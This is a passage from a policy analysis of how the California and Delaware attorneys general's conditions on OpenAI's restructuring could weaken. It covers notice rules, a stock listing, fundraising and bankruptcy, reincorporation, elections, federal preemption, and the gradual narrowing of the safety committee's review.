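A smaller change might not require notice. *Not For Private Gain* cites Article III of OpenAI Group's certificate as the source of both the mission and the mission-only rule. The Foundation has to approve any change to that article, but the 21-day notice requirement covers only changes to the mission itself. The Foundation could therefore consent to deleting the mission-only rule without changing the mission, and argue that it owed California no notice. Bonta could answer that paragraph 8 promised him the rule would be in the certificate, but by then the rule might already have been deleted.

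The table shows how these and other changes would work under the California memorandum:

| Change | Who has to agree | Notice to the attorney general |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the memorandum | The attorney general and the Foundation | Not needed, since he has to sign |
| Giving up the Class N stock | The Foundation's board | Probably 21 days |
| Changing OpenAI Group's mission | OpenAI Group and the Foundation | 21 days |
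| Deleting the mission-only rule but keeping the mission | OpenAI Group and the Foundation | Not clearly required |
| Materially changing the Safety and Security Committee's authority | The Foundation's board | In advance, but with no set number of days |
| Listing shares on a stock exchange | OpenAI Group and probably the Foundation | None, unless control or the Class N rights change |
| Moving either headquarters out of California | The boards | 21 days |

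Only the first change needs the attorney general's agreement. The Foundation's board is the main protection against the others, but most of its members also run the company that would want those changes.

### A stock market listing

On 8 June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had confidentially submitted an S-1, the document a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public. It had not decided when to list (Wehner 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). In September Altman said it was an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). By 1 December the company expected to list in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*).

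OpenAI does not appear to have published the filing yet, so investors cannot see how it describes the conditions. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofits, has asked the SEC to make the company disclose all its governance risks and what they could cost shareholders, according to a July article on the Chinese financial news site 中财网, *OpenAI IPO治理风险巨大 投资者警惕非营利控制* (2026).

OpenAI's filing to go public could help the attorneys general. A company that goes public in the United States normally has to publish its certificate of incorporation, its bylaws and its most important contracts, although it can redact some details. The contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group should be among them, because it lets a committee of the Foundation, the controlling shareholder, stop the company from selling its main product. Outsiders could then check whether the committee's approval right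 covers training and internal tests.

Shareholders would also have a reason to care whether OpenAI described the committee honestly. If OpenAI played down the committee's power and the shares fell after a halted release, shareholders could sue. They would have little ground for complaint if the prospectus had warned them that the committee could halt any release.

Dilution would probably be modest. If OpenAI Group sold $60 billion of new shares at its latest valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 23% stake would shrink to about 22%. A listing might even protect the Foundation's chosen directors, because two-thirds of the votes are harder to assemble from thousands of scattered shareholders than from a few large ones.

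The pressure on directors is a bigger concern. If the committee delayed a model today, employees and private investors might complain. If the company were listed, a delay could reduce its market value by $100 billion within an hour, and fund managers would press the directors about it for days. The mission-only rule requires directors to ignore this pressure on safety and security matters, but they would know that the Foundation's own wealth had fallen with the share price.

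### Running short of money

OpenAI's recent fundraising shows how investors might gain influence over the conditions. In September the company hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but by December it was seeking no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* that some investors had cut their commitments during a fall in AI shares. Investors from the United Arab Emirates and the investment firm Coatue were leading the round, according to *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026). Two competitors, SpaceX and Anthropic, had already gone public and could raise money from a much larger pool of investors.

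In 2025 investors made about $19 billion of funding depend on the restructuring. A future investor could ask for the Class N stock or a weaker safety committee, although OpenAI is not desperate for money while it can still raise it at a $1.25 trillion valuation. The directors could then tell Bonta, perhaps sincerely, that OpenAI needed the money to carry out its mission. A court would find that argument much harder to reject than an open breach of the memorandum, because directors may honestly believe that a well-funded OpenAI with fewer safeguards is better for humanity than a poorly funded one with more.

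If OpenAI Group went bankrupt, the Foundation could lose control of it without consenting. Shareholders are paid last in a bankruptcy, after lenders and suppliers, so a reorganization could cancel both the Foundation's ordinary shares and its Class N stock. The court might also let the company abandon its contract with the Foundation. It could approve a sale of the company's models, chips and research to a buyer with no charitable parent, much as the Verity court freed a hospital buyer from California's conditions. The Foundation would still exist, and Bonta and Jennings would still supervise it, but it would have no company to oversee and very little money.

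If OpenAI went bankrupt, the attorneys general would have to ask the bankruptcy judge early to attach safety terms to any sale. The judge would mainly be concerned with getting creditors paid, and the highest bidder might be a developer with a worse safety record than OpenAI's.

### Moving out of California or Delaware

OpenAI's promise to keep its headquarters in California has a large exception. Paragraph 1 makes the promise "subject to" the Foundation's ability to advance the mission and both boards' fiduciary duties. If the directors concluded that moving to Texas would better serve the mission, they could move the headquarters there after giving 21 days' notice.

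The memorandum would still bind the Foundation after a move. To avoid the Supervision Act, the Foundation would have to give up its operations and assets in California, which would be difficult while its main asset was a company with thousands of employees there.

Changing the state of incorporation would be more serious than moving offices. Tesla reincorporated in Texas in 2024 after a Delaware judge struck down Musk's pay package. If the Foundation did the same, Texas law would normally govern its directors, and Jennings would lose the clearest basis for her authority.

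California's 21-day rule covers moving the headquarters but does not mention changing the state of incorporation. Jennings is in a better position, because the Delaware Department of Justice says she has a right to advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance". Leaving Delaware would surely be such a change. She could ask the Court of Chancery to stop the move, arguing that the directors were trying to avoid supervision. Bonta could also object, because paragraph 5 of his memorandum defines the directors' duties by Delaware law.

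### Elections

Voters kept both officials in office in November 2026. Bonta won a second full term with about 64% of the early count (Daily Bruin, *Rob Bonta wins another term as California attorney general*, 2026). His Republican opponent, Michael Gates, had briefly worked in the Justice Department under President Trump (Law360, *Calif. AG Rob Bonta Wins 2nd Term Over Michael Gates*). In Delaware, Jennings easily won her primary in September (Bouthier, *Jennings easily wins Democratic primary for Attorney General*, 2026), and Democrats then won every statewide office (Byrne, *Delaware Democrats deliver big wins in statewide races*, 2026).

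The new terms of office begin in January 2027 and last four years, so the people who negotiated the conditions could be enforcing them until early 2031. That continuity would help, because they know what OpenAI told them in 2025 and have staked some of their reputation on the deal. But California limits its attorneys general to two terms, so Bonta will have a successor by then. Leading AI developers expect enormous changes in their technology before 2031, and the conditions must still work after that.

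A successor would inherit the memorandum, because Bonta entered into it on behalf of the people of California, but the successor would not have to act on it. OpenAI's executives only have to be "available" for quarterly meetings, so OpenAI would not be in breach if the office stopped asking for them. Hiring experts is also at the attorney general's "sole discretion". Because hardly anyone else can sue to enforce a charity's purpose, a few years of neglect in both states would leave the conditions in force but almost useless.

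The AI industry has the money to influence who becomes attorney general in either state. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was an early backer of Leading the Future, a political group that launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry. There is no clear public evidence that AI companies spent heavily on either state's 2026 attorney general race. The risk is greater in Delaware than in California, because Delaware has only about a million people and statewide campaigns there cost much less.

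For now, leniency toward OpenAI would be politically unwise. In June 2026, days after the company's confidential IPO filing, several states subpoenaed it over possible harm to users (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*). *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) puts the number of attorneys general at 42 and lists data practices and child protection among their concerns. By the end of September, OpenAI had sent notices to 100 outside organizations about incidents involving its models, according to Duball. An attorney general who dropped the conditions amid this scrutiny would have to explain why to reporters, and probably to colleagues in other states.

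This protection depends on news coverage. If OpenAI went three years without a public accident, any voters who had heard of the Class N stock would forget about it.

### Federal law

Congress could override state law, and the federal government has tried to limit state regulation of AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to create a task force that would challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, and as of early December 2026 Congress does not appear to have passed a statute that does so.

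By the end of September 2026 the White House had also reached a safety agreement with the leading developers. OpenAI and others promised more internal oversight and independent audits, but the agreement is nonbinding, according to Duball. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said developers would have to make their commitments "more specific". OpenAI could cite the agreement when asking the states to hold back, but because the agreement is voluntary, it gives OpenAI no legal defense against them.

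Charity law would probably survive most attempts to override state AI laws because it applies to charities in general. Jennings supervises the Foundation for the same reason she supervises a Delaware school or museum, and its directors would have the same duties if OpenAI were in another industry. The version of the 2025 ban that passed the House exempted general laws that treated AI like comparable technology. A statute aimed at AI rules would threaten SB 53 much more than charity law, because SB 53 applies only to AI developers.

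The conditions are more open to legal challenge than charity law in general, because they refer to halting "models or AI systems". If Bonta asked a judge to enforce the committee's power over releases, OpenAI could argue that California was using charity law to regulate AI.

The Supreme Court considered a similar problem in *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995). Customers had sued the airline for cutting the value of frequent flyer miles they had already earned, and federal law barred states from regulating airlines' prices and services. The court blocked the claims under Illinois's consumer fraud law but allowed the claims for breach of contract, because the airline had chosen those obligations itself.

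If courts read a future AI statute in the same way, California could lose its consumer-law claims against OpenAI but still enforce the memorandum, which would be a good reason to have both. OpenAI would reply that an airline designs a frequent flyer program to attract customers, whereas OpenAI made its promises to a state official who could have sued to block its restructuring. This is a serious argument, and whether it succeeds would depend on the wording of the statute. Congress could also settle the question by including agreements with state officials in the ban, so the two attorneys general have reason to read any federal bill before it passes.

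### Narrowing through practice

The conditions could also weaken without a vote, a sale or a new law, because many of the safety terms are vague enough that their meaning could depend on how they are applied. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain suggested that how OpenAI implemented its new structure might matter more than the legal outcome.

The committee's oversight could weaken through a series of small changes. Suppose that in 2027 the committee reviews every new model before release. In 2028 OpenAI Group starts releasing updates every two weeks and sends the committee only the large ones. By 2029 the committee gets a summary of the tests after employees have used the model for a month. OpenAI could describe each step as a sensible way to save directors' time and argue that none was a "material" change to the committee's authority, so California might get no notice of any of them.

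Prolonged silence from the attorneys general also makes a narrow reading of the conditions more plausible, because courts often interpret an ambiguous contract by looking at how the two sides behaved before the dispute. If Bonta objected in 2030, OpenAI could show that the committee had worked this way for years, that its executives had mentioned it at quarterly meetings, and that nobody from the state had complained.

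In paragraph 28, Bonta "reserves all rights and waives none", so OpenAI would find it difficult to claim that he had given up a right by not using it. But a judge could still treat his silence as evidence of what an unclear phrase, such as "effective approval right", originally meant.

The office can prevent this with little effort. Paragraph 18 lets it help set the agenda for its meetings with OpenAI, so it could ask at each one which releases, training runs and internal tests the committee had and had not reviewed since the last meeting. If the number of unreviewed items grew, a lawyer could write to OpenAI the same week to object. The letter would take an hour to write and could be the state's best evidence in 2030.
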